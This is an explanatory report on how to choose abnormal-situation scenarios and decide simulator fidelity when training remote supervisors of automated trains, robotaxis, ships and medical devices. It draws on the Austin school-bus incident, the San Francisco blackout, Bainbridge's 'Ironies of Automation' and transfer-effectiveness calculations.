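# Simulator fidelity and abnormal-situation training for remote supervisors of automated trains, medical systems, road vehicles and ships

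## What remote supervisors do and what their training must achieve

Remote supervisors monitor automated trains, road vehicles, ships or medical systems from a distance, answer requests for help and, in some jobs, take control when the automation cannot continue. They work in remote operation centres, which may be in another city or on another continent. Their work is hardest in abnormal situations: faults, lost connections and outside events that the automation does not handle as it does in normal service. These situations are rare for any one machine, and some are dangerous, so supervisors often practise them in a simulator, which reproduces enough of the real task to rehearse it.

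The people who design or approve training for remote supervisors must choose which situations to include and how closely the simulator should match the real system. They often assume, without checking, that a closer copy trains better and that people who have practised abnormal situations understand the automation more accurately. Both assumptions are plausible, but whether they hold depends a good deal on what the supervisor does, which differs between a railway and a hospital.

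### Four events from the operator's chair

An automated train brakes to a stop on open line because its sensors have detected something beside the track. An operator in a distant control room gets an alert, opens the forward camera and finds animals near the rails. Brandenburger and Naumann used the case of animals near the track to demonstrate a workstation they designed for this job in 2019. The operator has to judge whether the way is clear, take over, drive the train past at a cautious speed and hand control back. The video reaches her late because the camera, compression software, radio link and decoder each add a delay, and compression also removes detail. A railway may have to lower the permitted speed when the delay grows.

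Railways classify automated trains by grade of automation (GoA). At GoA1 a driver drives, and technical systems only enforce signals and speed limits. At GoA2 the train accelerates and brakes by itself between stations, while a driver in the cab watches the track and takes over if something goes wrong. GoA3 trains have an attendant on board but no driver, and GoA4 trains need no staff on board. Remote drivers matter from GoA3 upwards, when nobody sits in the cab to deal with animals on the track. Nuremberg's metro has run without drivers for years, but on a closed network where any intrusion stops traffic in the affected section, a protection that open main lines lack.

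The robotaxi example comes from a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car's software sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote agent in Novi, Michigan. Four other vehicles had driven past the bus by the time the agent replied "No". The robotaxi then passed the bus with the arms still extended. There was no crash.

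The preliminary findings do not establish what the agent could see or why the answer was wrong. But a loading school bus was a foreseeable event by then. In October 2025 a federal regulator had opened an inquiry into similar incidents, and in December Waymo had notified the regulator of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles.

Suppose an unattended coastal freighter loses its radar at night and an alarm appears in the shore control centre. The operator must work out whether the radar has failed or only the data link, whether the cameras alone would reveal a small boat ahead, and whether the ship should slow down or hold its position. An officer on board could look out of the window and feel the sea, which is why crews often switch off the autopilot and steer by hand in rough weather. Operators ashore cannot steer by feel in this way. *Human Factor Issues in Remote Ship Operations*,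 a 2021 review, describes this loss of contact as part of a wider problem, in which shore operators must act as captain and crew at once through cameras, satellite positioning and other sensors.

Medical automation usually has a clinician close by. Suppose a pump adjusts the dose of a drug from a sensor reading, and the sensor slips, causing the dose to climb. A nurse at the bedside can look at the patient, check the sensor and stop the pump. A doctor who supervises intensive-care beds from a distant hub may see the same numbers and a camera picture, but has to telephone someone at the bedside to get any of this done. Most of the medical evidence on simulators and automation concerns staff at the bedside or in the operating room, so it is much more informative about how people learn to handle a device than about how they supervise one through a screen and a telephone.

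### Watching, advising and driving

The four operators do three kinds of work. Monitoring means following the state of a system and noticing when something is wrong. Remote assistance means giving the automation information, advice or permission while it keeps control of the movement, as the agent in Michigan did. Direct remote control, usually called remote driving for cars and trains, means operating the system from a distance.

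Usage is looser than these definitions. Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, divided the remote operator's role into remote vehicle assistance and remote control, and found that companies and standards bodies applied the terms inconsistently. "Remote operation", "remote supervision" and "teleoperation" can each cover anything from checking a camera feed to steering the vehicle, so a job title alone does little to define what training is required.

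Remote supervisors' jobs can differ widely, even among American robotaxi companies. Waymo says its agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", and only its US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes, could move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Tesla lets its operators take direct control as a last resort, at no more than ten miles an hour, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

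Driving a vehicle remotely requires different skills from answering its prompts. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay between vehicle and agent at about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad. A quarter of a second hardly matters for a yes-or-no answer, but it matters for steering, because a car at ten miles an hour covers more than a metre in that time, before the operator has begun to react. Remote drivers therefore have to learn to act on delayed video, while operators who answer prompts have to learn what the question means and what the car will do with the reply.

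Advice can have the same effect as control. In Austin the agent did not steer, but the agent's answer set a stationary car moving. Other forms of assistance are even closer to driving. In Nissan's concept, operators draw a path around an obstacle and the car follows it by itself. After a Waymo car struck a pupil in Santa Monica, a remote agent called the emergency number and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Because "advice only" describes who operates the car's controls, it is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong answer can do, and training designers should not take it to mean that the job is easy.

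The number of machines per person also matters. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or roughly one agent for every 43 cars, according to Axios's *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Nobody can watch 43 video feeds at once, so agents have to rely on the cars' requests for help, and a car that wrongly classifies a situation as normal sends no request. Requests also arrive in clusters. Thubron's *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines team* reports that a surge of requests during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistance and left groups of cars stopped at intersections.

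Those cars had stopped, as engineers intend when a vehicle cannot continue. Engineers call the safest state that the automation can reach on its own the minimal risk condition, and the conditions in which it is designed to work the operational design domain. The minimal risk condition is not always safe, because a car that stops in a line of traffic may endanger others until a person finds it a better place.

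### What automation leaves to people

The classic account of why such operators are hard to train is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who drew mostly on process plants and partly on aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

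Supervisors need skill to take over control, and they lose that skill without practice. An experienced process operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the novice, and may be unable to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsiness. This loss of skill matters because operators take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

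Knowledge fades in the same way, since people most easily recall what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom theory would stay with anyone without practical exercises. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Waymo requires its robotaxi agents to hold driving licences, so they too bring manual skills to the job, but few will have learned from ordinary driving how an automated car fails.

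Even a motivated person monitoring a display where very little happens cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. Monitoring therefore depends on alarms, and someone must notice when they fail. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer decides faster and weighs more variables, a task Bainbridge called impossible. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

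Her paper is a short argument that draws on a handful of studies and reports no measurements of its own. She makes an exception for operators who deal with frequent alarms, because they get plenty of practice during the day. That exception doesn't necessarily cover a busy robotaxi agent, because practice is specific to the kind of event. An agent could answer questions about double-parked lorries all week and meet a collision once a year, and the lorry questions would be little preparation for the collision. It seems better to ask how often operators meet each abnormal situation in service than to ask how busy they are.

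She also noted that manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Her point applies more strongly to remote supervisors, who connect to a stopped vehicle without that preparation. In field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles that Scholtz's team reported in 2004, remote operators needed about 29 seconds to understand the scene when the vehicle signalled that its planned route had failed, and 162 seconds when it requested help without giving a specific cause. The vehicles were experimental and the terrain varied, so the figures will not carry over to a city street, but the gap suggests that scenarios with a clearly labelled fault train supervisors for the easier part of the job.

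Bainbridge saw simulators as part of the answer, but a limited one. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a close copy of the real system and frequent practice to learn to react quickly and accurately. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training to teach general strategies, with practice at solving problems from incomplete information. She found it ironic to drill people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

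Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) are warier of treating training as the remedy, as that conclusion seems to do. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, they apply her notion of irony, a solution that enlarges the problem, to the human factors profession's reliance on training and procedures as well as on automation. Their caution is fair, because an operator who has rehearsed twelve faults may try to interpret a thirteenth as one of those.

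### Knowing the situation and knowing the machine

Operators can make mistakes because they have poor situation awareness or a faulty mental model, and the two kinds of mistake look alike to an observer. Situation awareness is what an operator knows at a given moment about the state of the system and its surroundings. The engineer Mica Endsley's widely used account divides it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. A mental model is the operator's longer-lasting beliefs about how the automation works, what it can sense and do, and how it fails.

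A remote supervisor can be well aware of the scene around a vehicle and still have a wrong mental model of how the vehicle works. During Move_UK, a British trial of automated driving, a car's software mistook a cloud of exhaust smoke above the street for a solid object and commanded a stop. A supervisor called to a similar incident might correctly see from the cameras that the road is empty, the smoke is drifting and the car is stationary with nobody near it. But if she believed that the car's sensors see through smoke as easily as she does, she might conclude that the brakes had failed and send a recovery truck. If this were a training exercise and the instructor paused it to ask only what was around the car, her answers would be correct and would not reveal her misunderstanding.

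Conversely, an operator can understand how a system works but lose track of its current state. At a robot rescue competition in 2002, an operator who presumably knew how his robot's camera worked turned it to the left to inspect something, forgot to turn it back and drove the robot into the crowd.

These errors call for different practice. More time at the screens may help with the camera error, but it will do little about the smoke error unless the exercise lets the supervisor discover how the car's software responds to smoke. That requires a simulator whose automation makes the same mistake as the car's software.

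Working remotely also changes the information operators use to build situation awareness. They cannot feel acceleration, they lose much of the sound and some of the depth in the picture, and they are in no personal danger. Remote drivers have described driving "deaf" or feeling as if it were a game. Operators may gain views from all around the vehicle and data from the rest of the fleet, but each extra feed takes attention to read, so more information can slow them down. Much of the research on regaining awareness studied drivers who sat at the wheel of the car they were supervising, and someone who joins the scene from outside probably needs longer to understand it.

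### What "fidelity" can mean

Fidelity is the degree to which a simulator resembles the real thing, but resemblance can be understood in many ways. In 1995 Albert Rehmann collected more than twenty versions of the concept from flight simulation alone. Wahl (2019) observed that people usually limit fidelity to technology and assume that high fidelity means a close physical likeness. Wahl proposed "social fidelity" to include how trainees learn together.

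Fidelity has three main meanings. Physical fidelity is how closely the simulator matches the real system's look, feel and layout. Functional fidelity is how closely it matches the real system's responses, including the behaviour of its automation. Psychological fidelity is how far the exercise draws out the same attention, reasoning and stress as the real task. A framework that grew out of Norwegian ship-simulator training divides fidelity differently. It combines physical and functional accuracy as technical fidelity, uses psychological fidelity for the individual's problem-solving and mental models, and adds interactional fidelity, which is how accurately the exercise recreates the way people coordinate with one another and with their equipment.

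In the course behind that framework, twelve experienced maritime pilots did two days of exercises, steering simulated cruise ships in and out of Oslo in high winds on a replica ship's bridge with a 240-degree display. Learning the controls of the swivelling propellers required real levers and a simulated ship that responded correctly to wind and thrust. Understanding why one propeller disturbs the water around the other required problems to debate and a replay to discuss afterwards. The pilots practised teamwork by taking the roles of captain, pilot and helmsman and repeating each order aloud, so that the person who gave it knew it had been heard.

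The pilots noticed that the electronic chart and the view through the bridge windows did not quite match. This had caused no trouble in earlier courses, but it mattered this time because they were manoeuvring close to the quay. The same simulator was accurate enough for one exercise but not for another, so calling a simulator "high fidelity" means little unless one also specifies the feature and the task. The observers did not measure how the pilots performed at sea afterwards, so the case supports distinguishing between kinds of fidelity but does not show which kind teaches more. Comparisons of high- and low-fidelity simulators could help answer that question.

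For remote supervisors, the workplace may be easier to simulate than the events they must handle, which would reverse the usual order of difficulty. A cockpit or a ship's bridge is expensive to copy, but a remote supervisor's workplace is cheap to copy because it is a desk with screens. A training room can look identical to the operation centre and still show prompts that the real car would never send, or video without the real delay. It may also leave out the police officer on the telephone, or the nurse whom the supervisor has to talk through a task.

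The most important result of training is transfer, the effect of practice in one setting on performance in another. A good simulator score shows only that the trainee can perform well in the simulator. Practice can even make later performance worse, which psychologists call negative transfer. Small differences between the simulator and the real system might be enough to cause it. For example, a person who has learned to escape from a submerged training cabin may fail to escape from a real helicopter whose windows or harness release work differently. Negative transfer might also occur if a remote supervisor trains with a simulated car that always stops for a school bus, regardless of the answer she gives it.

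## Choosing the abnormal situations and the knowledge to train

If a simulated car stops for every school bus, whatever the trainee answers, the designers probably never planned for a wrong answer. To plan for one, they can start by listing the operator's tasks, then the ways the automation, the connection and the surroundings can fail. They then rank those failures by consequence and rarity, choose which ones to simulate, and write down what the operator must know to handle each. The last step is the slowest, because often only the software's engineers can tell whether what is written down is correct.

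### Listing the tasks

Job descriptions mostly cover ordinary work. Waymo's agents usually respond to requests from cars, but a crash such as the one in Santa Monica brings other tasks. Waymo certifies its Event Response Team for these, including coordination with emergency services. The task list for all other agents therefore needs to include recognising events that belong to that team and handing them over, an entry that is easy to forget.

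The list should also record what operators don't do. Waymo objects to comparing its agents to aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher monitors a flight throughout, whereas its agents only respond to requests. On every call, they first have to work out what the car is doing and what information it needs. Trainees wouldn't practise this if an exercise showed them a minute of driving before the request arrived.

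Trainees who already do the job by hand need a list of what will change. Braakman, van Schadewijk and Lammers (2025), in *Training guidelines, operational guidelines and instructions, training material*, prepared qualified drivers of the Dutch railway NS to drive a train between Hengelo and Enschede from a desk in Utrecht. They asked people with experience of remote driving what a newcomer should learn, and sorted the replies into four groups. The camera views, the buttons that select them, the map and the login were new at the remote desk. The driver's point of view, the network delay and some controls that had become buttons on a screen were different. The train radio, the sound and feel of the train and the option of a brake test were missing. The main thing drivers had to handle differently was a lost connection.

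This sorting is quick and good at exposing old habits that will mislead. On NS trains, drivers must keep operating a pedal to show that they are alert. The desk has a hand button instead, which caught several drivers out. But only four people answered the questionnaire, three from NS and one from the Swiss railway SBB, with experience ranging from one day to several years, so the headings are probably more useful than the entries. The respondents were also comparing two workplaces, so they listed cameras and buttons under "new" and did not mention how a train's obstacle detection might fail. A robotaxi company could use the same headings to compare its agents' work with ordinary driving, but it would need another source for the automation's failures.

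Braakman and colleagues also drew on a trial by SBB and the German research institute DLR of remote control as a fallback for trains that normally drive themselves. Experienced drivers operated locomotives from a control centre during shunting, and most of them needed only one or two half-hour runs to get used to the desk. The trial's recommendations were that operators must always be able to recognise a failed connection and that training must include the traffic controllers and trackside staff who work with them. If the desk takes an hour to learn, most of a longer course can go to abnormal situations and communication with these staff.

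### Finding out what can fail

Recall notices are a good source of automation failures, because the manufacturer has to describe what the system does wrong. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, is one example. On faster roads, a Waymo car that detects a flooded lane may slow down without stopping, although anyone watching it brake would assume it was about to stop.

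A poor connection can make the picture lose detail, arrive late or freeze, and each of these calls for a different response. On the NS train, the brakes come on automatically once the delay exceeds two seconds, and the remote driver must tell the safety driver on board about the trouble and hand over if it continues. Robotaxi companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars often seek a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside, when they cannot reach an agent in time (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). The agent may then be responsible for a car that she cannot see and that has stopped in a bad place. The failure list should include the worst delays as well as the typical ones. May Mobility gave an average one-way delay of 100 to 140 milliseconds but a worst case of 500, while Aurora and Tesla gave neither figure.

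People who already do the work know about failures that no engineer has written down. For *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 working remote drivers at five companies and interviewed four. Losing the connection was a major fear. One driver described feeling "completely disempowered" until it came back, even though the vehicle could make an emergency manoeuvre by itself. Another had found a separate telephone link useful for talking to passengers or police when the data link was down. A third said a pedestrian who thought the car was self-driving had jumped in front of it to see whether it would stop, which it did. A designer working only from the vehicle's specification would probably not think of that scenario.

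The drivers also wanted training in evasive manoeuvres, reaction tests with a safety driver in the car, set phrases for urgent communication and knowledge of the local streets, including where the signal is weak. They thought that training neglected stress. In the questionnaire, 69 per cent found remote driving more stressful than driving from inside the vehicle, and nobody found it less stressful. Companies did not share their training procedures, and there was no common standard. The sample is small, limited to those who chose to reply out of 35 people contacted, and operators cannot report failures they never noticed. The participants also drive vehicles remotely, so their list suits Tesla's operators better than Waymo's.

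Some failures in the surroundings affect the whole fleet at once, as when the San Francisco blackout cut power to nearly a third of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an agent. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the surge of requests overwhelmed the agents. At least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, in one case delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The surge also slowed answers on the hotline that firefighters and police needed to reach about the stopped cars.

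The queue was difficult because there were so many requests and the cars got in one another's way, even if no single request was hard. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law-school centre for internet policy, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street might mean freeing particular cars first. An agent who takes requests in order of arrival cannot do that. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to its depots in waves, a decision for whoever runs the shift. The blackout therefore belongs on the failure list as an exercise for a whole team, because practising dark traffic lights one at a time would miss most of the difficulty.

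### Ranking by consequence and rarity

Most abnormal events end harmlessly, which makes their consequences hard to rate. The Austin robotaxi hit nobody, so a ranking by outcome would put it near the bottom. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, graded events by what could have happened. They studied 25 trainees at Vay, the remote-driving company where Hans works. The trainees drove cars through Las Vegas from an operations centre, with a safety driver in the car. In 14,292 km of driving, safety drivers took control 183 times because of a trainee's error.

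The upper grades on their scale range from probable scratches to probable deaths. The grades below these cover events that would have forced other road users to react or broken a traffic rule. Running a red light is among the more serious of these events, and driving past a loading school bus would probably rank with it. The scale also grades hard situations that the trainee handled well, according to how badly they might have gone. In Las Vegas, 104 interventions fell in the grade for milder violations and disturbances, and only two in the grades for probable damage to the vehicle.

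Hans and Adamy also sorted the interventions by cause: braking late for a sign, failing to stop as a light turned red, responding too late to other road users or obstacles, drifting out of the lane to the left or right, and other causes. Beginners' most conspicuous errors were braking late and responding late, and interventions of all kinds dropped steeply over the first 400 km. Supervised practice on ordinary streets seems to deal with these errors, so they are a low priority for simulator time.

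The Las Vegas list is much less helpful for abnormal situations, because it excludes technical failures and other road users' misbehaviour. Including them would not have helped much with the rarest events. The trainees drove about 8,900 miles in total, so an event that happens once per million miles had less than a 1% chance of occurring.

Live service covers enough miles to produce rare events, but spreads them over so many people that each person seldom meets one. Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week in February 2026, and its 70 or so agents on duty around the clock amount to 11,760 agent-hours a week. At an invented rate of one per million miles, an event such as a request for help from a car beside a collapsed pedestrian would occur about four times a week, or once every 2,940 agent-hours. An agent who works 1,800 hours a year would meet one about every 1.6 years. If the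 events arrive at random, more than half of the agents would get through a given year without one.

Outsiders cannot replace the invented rate with a real one, because all seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often agents help their cars. A company's own trainers can use its records. They can also work out how common an event must be for agents to handle it regularly in live service. For every agent to handle an event every three months, it has to occur about 6.5 times per million miles. Rarer events need practice outside live service if a mistake would be serious enough to justify the time.

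The result depends on who handles the event. If ten of the 70 agents on duty formed a special team for it, each would meet it about four times a year, which might be enough to stay in practice. The other sixty would need to practise only the handover, but they would have to do it correctly with almost no experience of what follows. Events can also cluster, so an agent may meet many at once or, if she is away, none. An agent on shift during the San Francisco blackout could have answered more questions about dark traffic lights in one afternoon than in the rest of her career.

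Designers also have to decide what to leave out. Braakman and colleagues judged each topic by whether it applied to their prototype, whether trainees needed it to take part safely and whether teaching it would spoil the experiment. They left out driving style, for example, because they wanted to see how drivers would behave without instruction. They postponed derailments, trains coming apart, emergency calls and how to verify a train's location at start-up when the picture is poor. This was reasonable for a trial without passengers and with at least two test drivers in the cab. A railway that used the same syllabus for trains with nobody on board would omit the situations in which the remote driver has the least help.

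### Writing down what the operator must believe

Trainers can use a failure list to see what can happen, but to see what a trainee is likely to misunderstand, they also need a list of statements about the automation. Each statement must be specific enough for an engineer to mark as true or false, such as "If I answer 'No', the car may drive on within seconds". A goal like "Understands the system's limitations" is too vague to teach or test.

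Some of these statements concern what the automation senses and what it does in response, which are easy to confuse. The car in the flood recall could sense the water but responded wrongly, so an agent who had learned only that "the car detects flooding" would be dangerously wrong about what it would do next.

Operators also need to know when the automation requests help. Waymo's cars requested confirmation at some dark traffic lights and crossed others without it, so the absence of a request does not show that a car has interpreted the scene correctly. After the blackout, Waymo began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. An agent who learned the old pattern might expect requests that no longer come. Each statement on the list should therefore give the software version it applies to.

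Agents are perhaps most easily given false reassurance about what the automation does with their answers. Every company told Senator Markey's office that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality", and Waymo that its system can reject suggestions. An agent who hears this in training has a reason to take less care, since the car will supposedly catch her mistakes. Unless the engineers can state which wrong answers the car rejects, it's safer to teach agents that nothing will check their answers.

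An operator must know what happens if she doesn't answer, because that determines how long she can take to think. The NS train brakes to a halt when its link fails. A robotaxi waiting for a reply may stay where it is, which is harmless in a car park but serious in front of a fire station. Operators who believe that waiting is always safe will focus on answering accurately and neglect the queue of requests.

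The hardest statements to write are about failures that the automation does not detect, because these failures trigger no request or alarm. The operator needs to know which outside signs should make her doubt the automation, such as a call from a police officer or several cars stopping at the same junction. If those signs cannot reach her, training cannot help her, and someone else has to look for the failures.

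A fact about the software belongs in the training if an operator who believed the opposite would act differently. This does not require operators to know how a neural network classifies an image.

### The school bus in Austin

The NTSB is still investigating the Austin case (HWY26FH007) and has not determined a probable cause. According to its preliminary report, the robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, in clear daylight on an undivided road. After the agent gave the wrong answer, the robotaxi passed the bus and another car followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all. The report gives no information about the agent's licence, training or video delay.

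Given the same facts, Senator Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information and why the car followed unsafe guidance. The lack of a US licence is an unlikely explanation because, according to Markey's report, Waymo's agents without one work overseas, and this agent was in Michigan. The agent also had to say what was in the picture, which does not require knowledge of Texas traffic law.

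An ordinary delay is not a convincing explanation either. Three cars had passed the bus after the robotaxi stopped, and a fourth passed between the question and the answer, so a picture a fraction of a second old would still have shown a stationary bus with its arms out. A frozen or heavily compressed picture might explain the error. Strobing lights could also look dark in a still image taken between flashes, although nothing published shows that this happened.

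Whether the car follows bad advice is the most important of the three questions. In this case, one Waymo car failed to reject a wrong answer about a school bus. That is enough to refute an assurance that such cars always ignore dangerous advice, but not to show how often they reject bad advice in other situations.

Until the NTSB explains the answer, trainers can only consider what would have helped under each plausible explanation.

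| Possible reason for the wrong answer | What training could do | What would need another remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent overlooked the lights and stop arms | Give practice with recorded bus stops at the video quality of live service | A second agent's check for questions about school buses |
| The picture did not show them clearly | Teach agents to recognise a poor picture and refuse to guess | Better video, and a reply that means "cannot tell" |
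| Passing drivers made it seem that the bus was not loading | Include scenes in which other drivers break the law | Little else |
| The agent expected the car to check again before moving | Show what the car does after a wrong "No" | Software that stays put while the stop arms are out |
| The agent pressed the wrong button | Very little | A confirmation step |

Training could plausibly have prevented the error in four of these five cases. A car that rejected the answer would have prevented the violation in all five, provided that its own sensors had recognised the stop arms, so the software is the better place for the main defence. Practice is still worthwhile, because the car requested help when its own identification of the scene was uncertain.

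An earlier fault led to the same violation with no agent involved, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do, and some cars that had stopped for a bus then drove on because the software determined that they were in its way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault and updated every affected car by 17 November. On Waymo's account, agent training could not have prevented these violations. The feature had caused no such trouble before the August release, which is a good reason to review the failure list whenever the software changes.

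The Austin car passed the bus two months after the fix. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that investigators added an incident of 25 March 2026 to the case. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had worked, because most of the recorded incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March.

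Training designers need to know how many of the later incidents involved an agent's answer, but that figure is missing. If most did, school buses deserve a large share of simulator time. More practice for agents would do little to protect children crossing the road if the cars mostly drove on without requesting an agent's input.

Enough is already known about the Austin case to build an exercise from it. The trainee is connected to a simulated car that has stopped opposite a school bus, sees other drivers go past and receives the same yes-or-no question as the Austin agent. If she answers "No", the car drives on. The set should also include parked buses with their lights off, for which "No" is the right answer. Otherwise, trainees will soon learn to answer "Yes" without looking.

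## Does a closer copy of the real system teach more?

The school bus exercise could run on an ordinary laptop with a recorded video and two buttons, or in a replica of the operation centre with every camera view, a simulated data link and an actor playing a police officer on the telephone. The replica would cost far more. Since the 1950s, researchers have tested whether closer copies teach more, mostly on medical students, pilots and mechanics. They sometimes do, but the advantage is usually smaller than the extra cost would suggest. These tests don't show that the laptop is good enough for remote supervisors, because few of them involved unexpected events, and the trainees were learning to do a job by hand, not to supervise a machine that does it.

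### Shared elements and overloaded beginners

The case for a close copy goes back to 1901, when the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed the theory of identical elements. In this theory, practice at one task improves performance at another to the extent that the two have elements in common. Someone who has learned to judge distances from a delayed video picture in a simulator should do it better in service, because that part of the job is the same in both places. By the same reasoning, each feature that a designer leaves out is a missed chance to improve performance in service.

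Simulator builders took this as a reason to copy everything they could afford, as Doozandeh (2020) shows in *From Surface Realism to Training Considerations*, a review of more than 100 works on maintenance, aviation and medical training. In 1954 Miller drew a curve on which training improves steeply at first as the simulation becomes more complete, then hardly at all, but never gets worse. He advised buyers to stop at the point of diminishing returns, beyond which more realism wastes money.

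The theory is less helpful than it looks because it gives no way to count elements. A simulator can match the operation centre in the colour of its desk, or in having a car that drives on after the supervisor gives a wrong answer. Nobody would give these equal weight, but a designer cannot use the theory alone to decide which to pay for.

Alessi argued in 1988 that the best level of fidelity depends on how advanced the learner is, and that high fidelity mainly helps people who have some expertise. A beginner has to find the few cues that matter among many that don't, and can run out of attention before learning anything. For such a learner, Miller's curve would rise and then fall. Fink and Shriver's 1978 review of military maintenance training had similarly reported that details and tools the exercise did not need confused trainees and slowed them down.

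Both theories could be right, since one is about which skills carry over once learned and the other is about which skills a person can learn. A beginner may learn only a few of the many elements that a detailed simulator shares with the real system. Training should therefore start simple and add detail later, a sequence for which Kim, Sharma and colleagues (2021) cite Alessi in *The continuum of simulator-based maritime training and education*. A new robotaxi agent might begin with single pictures and one question, and work with the full set of cameras, the delay and the queue of other requests only after she can answer reliably.

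Trainers still have to add the detail back before live service. Ritchie, Pacilli and Nataraja (2023), in *Simulation-based education in urology*, warn of "negative learning", in which trainees come to treat whatever the simulator lacks as unimportant. If the manikin never turns pale or sweats, trainees may stop looking for pallor and sweat in patients.

### Measuring what simulator practice is worth

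The most direct way to measure transfer is to count how much practice on the real system a simulator saves. Suppose that trainees without a simulator need C hours on the real system to reach the required standard, while trainees who first spend S hours in a simulator need only E hours. Two standard measures follow:

Percent transfer = (C − E) / C × 100

Transfer effectiveness ratio = (C − E) / S

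In an invented example, one group needs 10 hours on the real system, and another needs 7 hours after 4 hours in a simulator. Percent transfer is (10 − 7) / 10 × 100, or 30%. The transfer effectiveness ratio is (10 − 7) / 4, or 0.75, so each simulator hour replaced three-quarters of an hour on the real system. If the simulator group had needed 11 hours, both figures would be negative, indicating negative transfer.

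Percent transfer ignores how long trainees spent in the simulator, so a designer could raise it just by keeping them there longer. The transfer effectiveness ratio accounts for simulator time, but not for cost. The second group trained for 11 hours in all, one more than the first, which is worthwhile only if simulator hours are cheaper or safer than real ones. A simulator saves money when its hourly cost divided by that of real training is lower than the ratio. If a real hour costs £400 and the ratio is 0.75, the simulator saves money at any price below £300 an hour.

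Relative cost can also reverse the choice between two simulators. Suppose a more detailed simulator cuts the real training to 6 hours, which gives it a ratio of 1.0, but costs £350 an hour.

| Training (invented figures) | Real hours at £400 | Simulator hours | Transfer effectiveness ratio | Cost per trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 10 | 0 | n/a | £4,000 |
| Simple simulator at £50 an hour | 7 | 4 | 0.75 | £3,000 |
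| Detailed simulator at £350 an hour | 6 | 4 | 1.0 | £3,800 |

The detailed simulator teaches more but is worse value. It costs an extra £1,200 in simulator time and saves one more hour on the real system, worth £400.

The ratio also falls as practice goes on. If four more hours in the simple simulator cut the real training from 7 hours to 6, the overall ratio would drop to 0.5, and the ratio for the added hours alone would be only 0.25. Those hours would still be worthwhile at £50 each, because they would cost £200 and save £400, but at £150 each they would lose money. A company that looked only at the overall ratio could keep buying practice that cost more than it saved.

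Neither measure works well for abnormal situations. Both need a group that learns on the real system, and trainees can't safely learn by answering real questions about school buses and getting some wrong. A simulator could also score well on both measures if it made agents quick with the screens but taught them, falsely, that the car will catch their mistakes.

Most comparisons of high and low fidelity therefore give two groups similar training on different simulators and then compare their test scores. Because the tests differ between studies, reviewers convert the results to a standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, an SMD of 0.36 means that the average trainee in the better group would score higher than about 64% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were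 no difference.

### Heart sounds, kidney stones and resuscitation

Medical educators have run the most head-to-head comparisons. Norman, Dore and Grierson (2012), in *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning*, found 24 studies that compared high- and low-fidelity simulators and measured performance. Both kinds produced consistent gains over no simulator training. High fidelity added only 1% to 2% on average, and nearly all the studies found no significant advantage. Doozandeh puts the gain at 2% for listening to the heart and lungs, 1% for surgical techniques and 1.5% for complex tasks such as resuscitation. Researchers more often compare an expensive simulator with no simulator at all, a comparison that is likely to favour the simulator.

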